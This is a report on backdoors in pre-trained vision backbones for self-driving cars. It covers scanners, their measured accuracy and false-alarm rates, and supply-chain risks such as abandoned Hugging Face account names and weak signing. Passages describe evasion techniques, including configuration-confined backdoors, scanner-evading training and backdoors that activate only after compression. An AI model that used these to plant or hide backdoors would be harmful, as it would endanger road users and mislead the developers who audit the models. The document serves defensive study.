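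Conventional rules applied outside the network can prevent some errors. In Gao and colleagues' system, a separate layer limits the speed on bends and behind other vehicles. Removing the limit for vehicles ahead raised the number of failed test scenes from about 35 to 103 out of 433. But the system uses the same frozen encoder to locate the vehicle ahead and to plan the path, so a backdoor in the encoder could disrupt both at once. Radar, or a camera network with a different backbone, would provide a more independent check.

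### Could a production car already contain a backdoor?

The tests on production cars cannot show whether those cars have a backdoor. Both Wang, Xie and colleagues and Ma, Wang and colleagues used patterns computed to fool detectors without a backdoor. A car with a backdoor could have passed all of these tests, because it would respond abnormally only to a trigger the researchers did not know.

A real attack would also be hard to recognise. If a car missed a stop sign with a sticker on it, investigators might blame dirt, glare or an ordinary weakness of the detector. They would need the network's weights and the trigger to establish that a backdoor was responsible, and would have to show that a comparable clean network does not react to the trigger in the same way. Tracing the backdoor to a shared backbone would require the original file and a record of how the manufacturer retrained it. Normally,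 only the manufacturer or its supplier has that material.

Manufacturers may also keep it confidential if they discover a backdoor. Even in the published test of adversarial stickers, the public cannot tell which of the five possible models failed to display the stop sign. A lack of public reports would therefore be only weak evidence that cars on the road have no backdoors.

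## Trials of methods that inspect models and inputs for backdoors

A developer who doubts a shared backbone can look for a backdoor before using the backbone or after building the detector. Before use, the developer has only the backbone's weights and some clean images, and has to search without knowing the trigger. But finding a backdoor at this stage could keep it out of every product built on the backbone. After building the detector, the developer can examine its raw predictions or screen the images that reach it. Screening images in the car may catch the trigger itself, but only after someone has put it on the road.

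Researchers have tested both model inspection and input inspection, mostly on image classifiers and on detectors that the attacker poisoned directly. No published trial appears to have used a detector that inherited its backdoor from a backbone.

### Searching for a trigger class by class

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) is one of the best-known checks for image classifiers. To make a clean network label every picture "banana", an attacker normally has to change a large part of each picture. In a network with a backdoor for "banana", a small patch is enough. The method looks for a class with such a shortcut:

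1. The developer picks a class and searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn clean images x into x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces.
2. The search minimises the classification loss for the chosen class plus λ·Σ|m|, where λ is a weighting factor. The first term falls as more images receive the chosen label, and the second falls as the mask shrinks.
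3. The developer repeats the search for every class, which gives one mask size per class.
4. The developer then looks for a class with an unusually small mask, using an anomaly index: the distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD). An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the smallest masks cover 22, 88, 92, 95, 100, 104 and 110 pixels. The median is 95 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 7. The class with the 22-pixel mask has an index of 73 / (1.4826 × 7) = 7.0, so the network fails the test. If that mask covered 76 pixels instead, the index would be 1.8 and the network would pass.

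The search is slow for a network with many classes because it must be run once for each class, or 1,000 times for an ImageNet classifier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version, K-Arm, which concentrates on the classes whose masks are shrinking most quickly and cuts scanning time by 62% to 99%. It also describes GRASP, a way of training a backdoor to evade searches that follow the slope of the loss.

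### Scores for a backdoor designed to change tasks

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three ResNet-50 classifiers: a clean one, one with a BadNets patch backdoor, and one with their own backdoor, which they designed to carry over to detectors. They also ran AEVA, which needs only the classifier's outputs. For each class, AEVA uses many queries to estimate how sharply the changes that push images into that class are concentrated in one place. It then looks for an outlier among the classes.

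| Check | Threshold | Clean | BadNets | Designed to change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2 | 1.638 | 2.152 | 1.927 |
| AEVA | 4 | −0.651 | 4.568 | −0.653 |

Both methods caught the ordinary backdoor and missed the one that works in detectors. Neural Cleanse gave the network with the missed backdoor a score only 0.073 below the threshold and well above the clean network's. A threshold of 1.8 would have separated these three networks correctly, but one clean network is too few to tell how many false alarms that threshold would cause. AEVA gave the network with the missed backdoor almost the same score as the clean one, so no threshold would help.

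A possible reason is that both methods look for changes to ordinary photographs, while this backdoor's trigger was learned on a blank background. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They ran the checks on the classifiers before attaching a detection head.

### A backbone that arrives without its classifier

Neural Cleanse needs a list of classes to search. A backbone trained on unlabelled images has no classes, and a supplier may remove the classification layer from a backbone trained on labelled images. Without that layer, the standard ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers for each image, and the attacker could have tied the trigger to any combination of them.

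The developer could instead attach a classifier and search its classes, but this would work only if they included the attacker's target or something close to it. A search can also miss the target when the released network still has its original classification layer, because the target may not be among the listed classes, as with Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor.

DECREE, a method from 2023, does not need classes. It searches for a small pattern that gives different images nearly the same features, and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. According to Huang and colleagues, it uses part of the encoder's training data, which people who download an encoder rarely have.

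### Object detectors in the TrojAI programme

The largest trials of backdoor scanners took place in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme began in 2020, and its final report came out in January 2026. In each round, the organisers gave research teams a mix of clean and poisoned models, and the teams' software had to pick out the poisoned ones. NIST hosted the public leaderboard.

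Object detectors were harder to scan than classifiers because a scanner has to guess which kind of object the attacker wants to change, what it should become and which of the detector's many candidate boxes to manipulate. Scanners built for classifiers took about 50 hours per detector on average, while the time limit was 10 minutes.

A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed a faster scanner, ODSCAN. It first uses a few clean images to choose the most suspicious pairs of classes, such as "stop" turning into "speed limit". It then places a trial patch near an object and adjusts it for a few steps, trying to change all the boxes at once. After that, it continues with only the boxes that respond most strongly. ODSCAN restricts the patch to polygons because an attacker is more likely to use a sticker than to alter an entire street scene.

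ODSCAN scans object detectors for backdoors. Its reported accuracy was 94% on 594 models, 290 of them poisoned, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. The models covered four detector designs and six kinds of backdoor. ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds per model.

The leaderboard used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ODSCAN reached 0.951 in round 10, which used two designs and one dataset, and 0.926 in the more varied round 13. A customised version from the same group did slightly better in round 10.

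Clean detectors also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. In some, ODSCAN's search finds a patch that succeeds more than half the time. In poisoned detectors, the search often fails to recover the exact trigger and finds a patch that works only 50% to 70% of the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also compares the detector's confidence in the boxes that the patch changes.

Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans and conclude that they make the difference between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear. An alarm about such a weakness may still be useful to a car manufacturer, because somebody could exploit it with a sticker.

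The programme also tested scanners that look for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running any images through it. These scanners were fast and worked best on small models when clean and poisoned examples were available for comparison. In large models, the anomalies became too faint to detect. Methods developed for one type of model often failed on another, so a good score on complete detectors is weak evidence that a scanner would work on a backbone alone.

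### Comparing raw predictions with the training data

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DistScan, a method for detecting backdoors without searching for a trigger. DistScan examines a detector's predictions before non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes. A clean detector should predict classes in roughly the same proportions as they appear in its training data. Poisoning can shift the predicted proportions even on images without the trigger.

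The developer needs the raw predictions, a small set of clean images and the number of training objects in each class, but not the weights. DistScan discards predictions with a confidence below 0.0005, counts the rest by class and turns the counts into a distribution P. It then compares P with the training distribution Q using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½·Σ P·log(P/M) + ½·Σ Q·log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

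The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose the training data contain 50% stop signs, 30% speed limit signs and 20% warning signs. If the raw predictions are 49%, 31% and 20%, the divergence is 0.00007. If they are 40%, 45% and 15%, it is 0.012. DistScan reports a backdoor when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

The main test used 288 detectors trained on Pascal VOC or COCO. In the poisoned ones, the trigger affected every object in the image. The table shows the share of poisoned detectors that DistScan found, with 18 in each group.

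| Effect of the trigger | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False objects appear | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Objects disappear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Objects get the wrong label | 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |

Eleven of the twelve comparisons produced no false alarms, and the other produced one among 18 clean detectors (5.6%). These numbers are probably too favourable, because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same models they were testing. They report that choosing thresholds from clean models alone also works. With only 18 clean detectors in a group, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15% even when the test produced none.

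The results for Faster R-CNN depend heavily on the test settings. On VOC, average accuracy fell from 96.3% with the main test's cropped pictures of single objects to 67.6% with randomly chosen whole images. On COCO, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered it from 95.4% to 67.6%.

Attacks on a sign detector would probably be narrower than those in the main test. Wang and colleagues also tested three attacks from *BadDet*, including one that makes the detector miss objects of a chosen class, and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. The mean AUROC fell to 0.87 across the 18 new settings.

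ODSCAN did much worse in these trials. In the main test, it classified every detector as clean, for an accuracy of 50%. Wang and colleagues explain that it looks for a particular kind of object turning into another, while these triggers affected the whole scene. They also say it searches for patches of a single colour, and some of the triggers were chessboard patterns. The 94% from TrojAI and the 50% here can both be correct, because a scanner's accuracy depends on which backdoors it has to find.

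DistScan would probably miss many inherited backdoors. The attackers in these trials poisoned the training of the whole detector, so the head learned from manipulated examples. When a developer trains a new head on clean images, the head learns the correct class proportions. If the backbone's trigger features also stay inactive on clean images, as the gradient argument assumes, DistScan would have no shift in the raw predictions to measure.

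### A backdoor in one configuration of a network

All these scanners examine a single fixed network. Other networks, called SuperNets, contain many smaller networks that share weights, and the software chooses between them while it runs. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that uses a slow but accurate network in a storm, when it drives slowly, and a faster, less accurate one in sunshine. A SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ of these smaller networks. Training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours of graphics-card time, which is a reason to download one instead.

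Ordinary poisoning spreads to nearly all configurations because they share weights, so a scan of any one of them could reveal the backdoor. VillainNet confines it to a chosen configuration by training on triggered images with two goals:

L = δ·L_correct + 3·L_backdoor

L_backdoor is low when the chosen configuration gives the attacker's label, and L_correct is low when another, randomly selected configuration gives the correct label. The factor δ measures how much the two configurations differ, for example in the amount of computation they need. Training therefore pushes the second configuration more strongly towards the correct label, despite the trigger, when it differs more from the chosen one.

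The researchers tested the attack on classifiers for German traffic signs and small everyday pictures, not on detectors or cars. With a red square on the sign, the attack succeeded in 75.0% to 99.6% of cases in the chosen configuration. In the benchmark configurations, the rate was 1.7% to 17.0%.

Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a defender would have to test 66 configurations on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If a share φ of the configurations reveals the backdoor, random sampling takes 1/φ attempts on average, so these numbers correspond to shares of about 1.5% and 0.4%. A defender who wants a 95% chance of finding the backdoor needs about three times as many tests, or roughly 200 and 750.

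Even these figures assume a perfect test. The researchers used the real trigger to measure each configuration's attack success rate and counted the configuration as detectable if that rate was unusually high. A defender without the trigger would have to run something like Neural Cleanse on each configuration and could miss the backdoor even in a detectable one.

A manufacturer knows which configurations its car's software will use, so it can scan those instead of sampling at random. The attacker chooses a configuration that the software will use under certain conditions. If the car uses only ten configurations, scanning all ten covers every one that could affect it.

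### Checking each image for a trigger

TeCo tests images instead of models. It distorts an image in several ways, such as blurring it or adding noise, and records how severe each distortion must be before the model's label changes. For a clean image, the severity needed tends to be similar across distortions. A trigger may withstand one distortion and fail quickly under another, so large differences suggest that the image contains a trigger.

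Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on 1,300 clean and 1,300 triggered images for each of two poisoned ImageNet classifiers. The AUROC was 0.93 for BadNets and 0.76 for a backdoor designed to transfer between tasks. The F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered images found with the share of alarms that are correct, were 0.99 and 0.70. The two BadNets figures are inconsistent, since an F1 score of 0.99 on equal numbers of clean and triggered images implies an AUROC of at least 0.98. Still, the transferable backdoor was harder to detect by both measures. TeCo works only for classifiers, so a developer could not use it unchanged on a sign detector.

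BackdoorIDS, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, checks images before they enter a pre-trained encoder. It needs the encoder and the image, but no other data or knowledge of the trigger. When a trigger dominates the encoder's features, covering other parts of the image changes those features very little, but they change abruptly once enough of the trigger is covered. A clean image's features change more gradually as parts of it are covered.

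BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 patches and covers them one at a time in random order until three-quarters are covered. It calculates the features at each step and measures how far apart the first five sets are. It multiplies that distance by 5 for small encoders or 50 for large ones to set how close two sets must be to belong to the same cluster. If the sequence splits into more than one cluster, it flags the image.

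| Attack | Encoder | Test images | Triggered images found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | German traffic signs | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, convolutional | ImageNet | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, transformer | ImageNet | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | CLIP inside LLaVA-1.5 | Captioned photographs | 97.0% | 23.8% |

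These are inherited backdoors, but object detection was not among the reported tasks.

The false-alarm rates are high for use in a car. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 19% means nearly six false alarms a second. In the traffic-sign test, BackdoorIDS raised 523 correct alarms and 2,138 false ones, even though about 5% of the images carried a trigger, a far larger share than a car would encounter on the road. If every flagged image counts as an error, accuracy on clean signs falls from 75.0% to 56.0% according to the paper, though its published counts give about 64%.

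When BackdoorIDS used more than five images to set the clustering distance, its false-alarm rate fell close to zero in some tests, but it missed more triggers. With the transformer version of CLIP, it stopped recognising triggers when the images were heavily compressed.

Speed is another obstacle. On a high-end desktop graphics card, the check took about 0.03 seconds for the small pictures of signs and 0.2 seconds for ImageNet photographs with CLIP. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 0.033 seconds.

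The method would also be poorly suited to street scenes. In a 1,000-by-600-pixel frame, each of the 256 patches measures about 63 by 38 pixels, so one or two could hide an entire distant sign. A sticker on that sign would hardly dominate the whole frame's features. The check would probably have to run on each proposed sign separately, which nobody appears to have tried.

### Why most alarms could be false

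Developers also need to know how many backbones are backdoored. Nearly half the models in the ODSCAN trials were. The share in public repositories is unknown but presumably much smaller.

Suppose a developer scans 1,000 backbones, one of which has a backdoor. The scanner detects 90% of backdoored backbones and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. On average, it produces 0.9 correct alarms and 999 × 0.05 = 50 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct. The outlook improves if backdoors are more common:

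| Backdoored backbones among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

The scan is still useful in the first case because it reduces the number of backbones that need closer examination from 1,000 to about 51. A backbone that passes has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000.

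A second scanner with the same error rates would leave 0.81 correct alarms and 2.5 false ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both search for small patches, because a natural weakness in a clean network could set off both. Comparing the backbone with a trusted copy, or asking the supplier how it was trained, would give more independent evidence.

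### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained normally noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They proved that such backdoors can be planted in two situations, each under assumptions from cryptography or computational complexity.

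If a tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. The model behaves exactly like the original unless it finds a valid signature, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. Finding an input on which the two models differ would amount to forging a signature, so the proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. The proof does not cover a tester who can read the weights and might notice the part that checks signatures.

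A stronger theorem covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models, called random Fourier feature models. Their first layer has random weights that never change, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker trains the model correctly on clean data but draws the "random" weights from a specially constructed distribution. Telling this distribution from the usual one would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. A similar result holds for simple networks with random weights and ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, if another statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

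Neither proof settles whether a developer can find a backdoor in an ordinary backbone. The developer has the weights, so the signature theorem does not rule out detection. The stronger theorem does not cover networks such as ResNet-50, whose layers all learn from data. Someone may still find a way to build an undetectable backdoor into such networks.

The theorems also show only that some backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who only poisons training images has to accept whatever backdoor the training produces, and Neural Cleanse and AEVA both caught the BadNets example. Such checks force an attacker to use more elaborate methods, which may be harder to combine with the other requirements of an attack on the road. For example, a digital signature depends on precise input values, but a sticker's appearance changes with distance, light and the camera.

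The proofs apply to a tester who has never seen a working trigger. If a car records an image that sets off the backdoor, investigators have an example they could not have found by searching the model. A developer can also try to repair a model without first detecting a backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that reducing a backdoor's effect can be practical even where perfect detection is not. TrojAI added rounds for repairing models in its final year.

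## Audits of the model supply chain and the rules for vehicles

No scanner can prove that a pre-trained backbone is free of backdoors, so a developer also needs to know where the file came from and who could have changed it. Public repositories keep incomplete records of a file's origin and changes, and developers seldom check the records that exist. Vehicle law holds carmakers responsible for risks from their suppliers, but it doesn't prescribe how to check a pre-trained backbone.

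### Where someone could alter a backbone

A backbone can pass through several organisations before it reaches a car.

| Stage | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Add images that carry the trigger |
| Training | Change the training procedure or edit the weights |
| Publication | Release a poisoned version from the publisher's account |
| Repository | Replace the file or take over an abandoned account name |
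| Format conversion | Swap or edit the weights |
| Supplier | Tamper with the finished detector |
| Carmaker | Replace the network in a software update |

An attack on the training data can reach every product built on the backbone, but the attacker doesn't know which detection heads developers will add. An intruder at the supplier reaches only that supplier's customers but can poison the finished detector, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive retraining.

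The network in the car usually differs from the file the publisher released, because conversion software merges layers and often stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. On public repositories, third parties do much of this work. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest one, describes individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, and says they now influence much of what typical users can run.

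To verify a finished model, a user needs to know more than which organisation handled it last. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) calls for a provenance graph, which links the model to all the datasets, software and earlier models that went into it.

### The Caffe Model Zoo

In the same study as their traffic-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues audited one part of this chain, the Caffe Model Zoo. It was then the most popular source of pre-trained networks and listed 39 models. An entry typically linked to a GitHub page with a description, a download address for the weights and a SHA-1 hash (a short code computed from the file's contents). Caffe's download script checked the downloaded file against this hash.

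An attacker could get around this check by editing the Zoo's wiki so that an entry pointed to a poisoned file with its own valid hash. Replacing only the file would cause a mismatch, but users who downloaded the weights by hand might not check the hash. Twenty-two of the linked pages had no hash to compare.

The hash listed for one popular model, Network in Network, did not match the file. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The cause was probably a mistake rather than an attack. The author had changed the listed hash once, but neither the old value nor the new one matched the current file, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the author updated the weights and forgot to update the hash. The mismatch still shows that a failed check could go unnoticed on a well-known model.

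Conversion scripts also let developers use the Zoo's models in six other software frameworks, including TensorFlow and Keras, so a poisoned model could have reached people who had never used Caffe.

### Flagged models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face now hosts more than two million models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 models on the site that a security company's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) named in at least one GitHub project, and more than 5,000 projects named at least one. Developers had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 new ones and used them in over 1,200 online applications.

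One flagged model, a text classifier with about 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 projects. Five of those projects shipped it in software packages meant for production use.

The researchers then analysed how 1,156 Python files used the flagged models. None of the recurring code patterns verified a model's origin or removed unsafe parts. The method looks for frequent patterns, so a few projects may do this in their own way, and others may check models before the code runs. Still, flagged models evidently remain in use despite public warnings.

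These figures do not measure how common poisoned backbones are. The database flags unsafe operations inside a model, suspicious changes to a network's structure, and files that can run harmful code when opened. None of these checks would detect poisoned weights in a backbone with a normal structure.

### Abandoned account names

Programs usually request a Hugging Face model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the name and upload a different model at the old address. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) describe how this could affect projects that still use the old name.

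The replacement of a model with a stranger's file is hardest to notice if the original owner first moved the model to another account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, and projects keep working even after the owner deletes the old account. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the projects receive the stranger's file.

Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names and uploaded models that gave the two researchers remote access to any computer that ran them. They deployed these models through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which still listed the names. They found thousands of public code projects containing names that a stranger could register. Google has since introduced daily scans that block such models on Vertex AI, but the researchers wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

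The researchers behind both demonstrations work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, but the demonstrations succeeded on real services. The models they used contained harmful code rather than backdoored weights. A poisoned backbone could arrive by the same route and would attract less attention, because it would work normally on clean images.

Requesting a specific version prevents the substitution. The identifier for a version depends on the repository's contents, so the stranger's upload would have a different identifier and the download would fail. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend scanning the model and then keeping a copy in the company's own storage.

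### How many publishers sign their models

In 2024, signing on Hugging Face offered limited protection. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) found that users there signed individual changes to a repository, not the complete model, so a model could combine signed and unsigned changes. Only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face passed the study's quality checks, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a repository for Java software, and 100% on Docker Hub, which provides its own signing tools.

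Those percentages are shares of existing signatures, not of all models. The number of people who signed depended mainly on the repository's policy, and news of attacks had no measurable effect.

Support for signing whole models has improved since then. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its worked example is DashCamNet, a dashboard-camera detector whose classes include road signs.

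Model signatures help only if someone checks them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that although publishers have begun to sign models, checking the signatures when servers download the models is still a manual step.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder gained access to part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company makes a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it "verified clean".

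The company published this statement on 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion, while it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. The company did not explain in the statement how it had checked the model files. Developers who had recorded the hashes of their models before the intrusion could check the files for themselves.

### What a hash or signature proves

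SHA-256, the usual hash function today, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight in a model file changes that number. A hash that matches the reference hash proves that the file has not changed since the reference was computed, provided that the attacker could not replace the reference too.

The SHA-1 hashes in the Caffe Model Zoo are weaker than SHA-256 hashes. Since 2017, researchers have been able to create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest publisher could have a clean model inspected and then deliver a poisoned one with the same hash. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

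A signature connects the hash to an identity. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification under which the publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files and signs the list with a private key. Users verify the signature with the matching public key. Publishers can also use Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account and records the signature in a public log.

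A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key or account issued these exact files, but that person may have been dishonest or used a stolen key. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), Sigstore's log also doesn't record which repository distributed the files.

Signing protects only the files on the signed list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights but leave templates and metadata unsigned. In an image network, the unsigned files might include the code that defines its structure, where an attacker could add a structural backdoor.

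### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance record describes how someone made a file. SLSA, a framework for software security, has a format for recording the source code and the build environment. For a trained network, a useful record would also identify the training images and settings, and any earlier network the publisher started from.

Current signing tools record little about training data. Maruseac and colleagues write that their working group wants to add details such as training data sources, and Google (2025) describes covering datasets as a future goal. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that there is no efficient way to cryptographically link a verified statement about training data to the resulting model, so checks on the model alone may miss data poisoning.

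Even a perfect record would show only which images the publisher used, not whether any of them carried a trigger. An honest publisher can collect poisoned photographs from the web, train on them, and sign the resulting network along with an accurate record.

An AI bill of materials lists a product's components, such as its models, datasets and software libraries. CycloneDX and SPDX are common formats. The list doesn't detect backdoors, but if researchers later find one in a public backbone, a carmaker can use it to identify the affected cars. This works only if the camera supplier lists the backbone as well as its own finished detector.

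### Repeating the conversion or the training

Converting the network changes its file, so the publisher's signature does not match the converted copy. A user can instead repeat the conversion and compare the results. Software developers already check many ordinary programs this way. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that repeated builds exactly reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system.

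The researchers found much poorer records for compressed language models. None of the 198 popular Hugging Face repositories they examined documented the full environment used for the conversion, so nobody could verify the published files from the records alone. In a trial with four repositories that disclosed more than most, they could not reproduce any of the files in a widely used 4-bit format from the published details. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight files they tried on one common type of processor.

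Different processors and compilers round numbers differently, which can change the compressed weights. One compiler setting made the results identical on all the platforms tested, and the model's prediction error, measured as perplexity, rose by only 0.06%. Accepting near matches instead would be risky, because in the tests ordinary rounding differences could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and the statistical check missed a targeted change.

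Nobody appears to have measured how often outsiders could reproduce the conversion of a car's vision network. TensorRT, a common converter for graphics chips, chooses how to run each layer partly by timing the options, so two conversions of the same network can produce different files.

Repeating the conversion also reproduces any backdoor in the original network. An attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision and cause harm only once compressed, even if nobody tampers with the compression. Liu and Tsai state that their method cannot detect this attack. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the converted network as well as the original.

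If an auditor repeats the training with the published images, code and settings and gets exactly the same weights, nobody altered the weights separately. But the publisher would have to release everything, including the random starting values, and the auditor would have to control rounding differences over hundreds of thousands of training steps. The check would also miss a backdoor that came from triggers in the images, because the retrained network would learn the same backdoor.

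### Inspecting the network's structure

Comparing a network's layers and connections with the published design can reveal a structural backdoor, though a developer who loads the weights into trusted code already avoids that kind. The comparison does not detect a backdoor in the weights, because a poisoned ResNet-50 has the same structure as a clean one.

### One supplier's backbone

In a made-up example, a supplier of sign-recognition cameras downloads a ResNet-50 backbone, trains a detection head and hires another company to convert the network for the camera's chip. The supplier gets the hash from the publisher's website and knows whose signature to expect. The table shows which checks would expose each attack.

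| Attack | Hash | Signature | Structure inspection | Repeated conversion | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the weights in the repository | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger uploads poisoned weights under an abandoned account name | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A thief uses the publisher's key and website to release poisoned weights | No | No | No | No | Yes |
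| The publisher hides an extra connection in the network's code | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The conversion company swaps the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The publisher secretly adds poisoned images to the declared training data | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The publisher unknowingly trains on poisoned images | No | No | No | No | No |

The last column assumes that the supplier can repeat the backbone's training exactly from the published data and code, which is rarely possible. If the supplier can't, none of the other checks in the table protects against a stolen key or a dishonest publisher who poisons the weights. Hashes and signatures are still worth using because they are quick. A computer can hash a ResNet-50 file, which is about 100 megabytes, in less than a second.

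The carmaker has a harder task because it receives a camera containing the converted detector, which doesn't match any of the publisher's hashes or signatures. The supplier would have to keep the original, record each change and sign the finished network. Liu and Tsai recommend something similar for compression: the company that converts a model signs a list of everything it used.

If the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned images, the supplier has to rely on retraining the backbone and on the scanners described earlier. A record of the training data could help later if someone discovers which images carried the trigger.

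### Binding rules for carmakers

UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity entered into force in January 2021. The EU has enforced it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs approval under the regulation to sell new cars there.

The regulation requires a cybersecurity management system, which an approval authority certifies for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer has to:

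- identify and manage risks from suppliers
- collect and verify the necessary information through the supply chain
- assess the risks to the vehicle's critical elements
- test its security measures before approval.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

The regulation's list of threats includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A backdoored backbone fits this description, so an authority could ask how the manufacturer had dealt with the risk. But the regulation doesn't mention machine learning or training data, or require signatures, backdoor scans or retraining.

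These duties apply to the vehicle manufacturer. Suppliers take on some of them through contracts, and under the regulation manufacturers are expected to manage dependencies on "contracted suppliers". A university that offers a free backbone for download normally has no contract with the carmaker or the camera supplier. In practice, the carmaker depends on the camera supplier to check the backbone.

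UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to keep records of the software versions in approved systems, including data for checking their integrity. These records can help manufacturers find a network that someone replaced after approval, but not a backdoor inherited before approval, because the reference version would already contain it.

Other UN rules apply to particular driving functions. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function, and requires manufacturers to show, by complying with Regulation 155, that it is protected against cyberattacks. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems. The UN vehicle forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. Its draft requires a safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in use and a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence,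 that the system is safe. A manufacturer could include its checks on a backbone in that evidence.

The US does not apply these UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the road safety agency's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

### Voluntary standards

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, gives carmakers and suppliers a common method for managing cybersecurity. A customer assesses the supplier's ability to do the work, and the two agree in writing who is responsible for what. For off-the-shelf components, the developer has to gather security documentation and judge whether the component suits its intended use. This requirement fits a downloaded backbone better than the UN rule on contracted suppliers does, though the standard has no specific test for poisoned weights.

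The law does not require manufacturers to follow the standard, but many use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. A carmaker can also contractually require a supplier to follow it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including dataset quality, testing of AI components, monitoring during use and the argument that a system is safe enough. It focuses on errors and inadequate performance, but deliberate attacks fall mainly under the cybersecurity standards. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full ISO standard.

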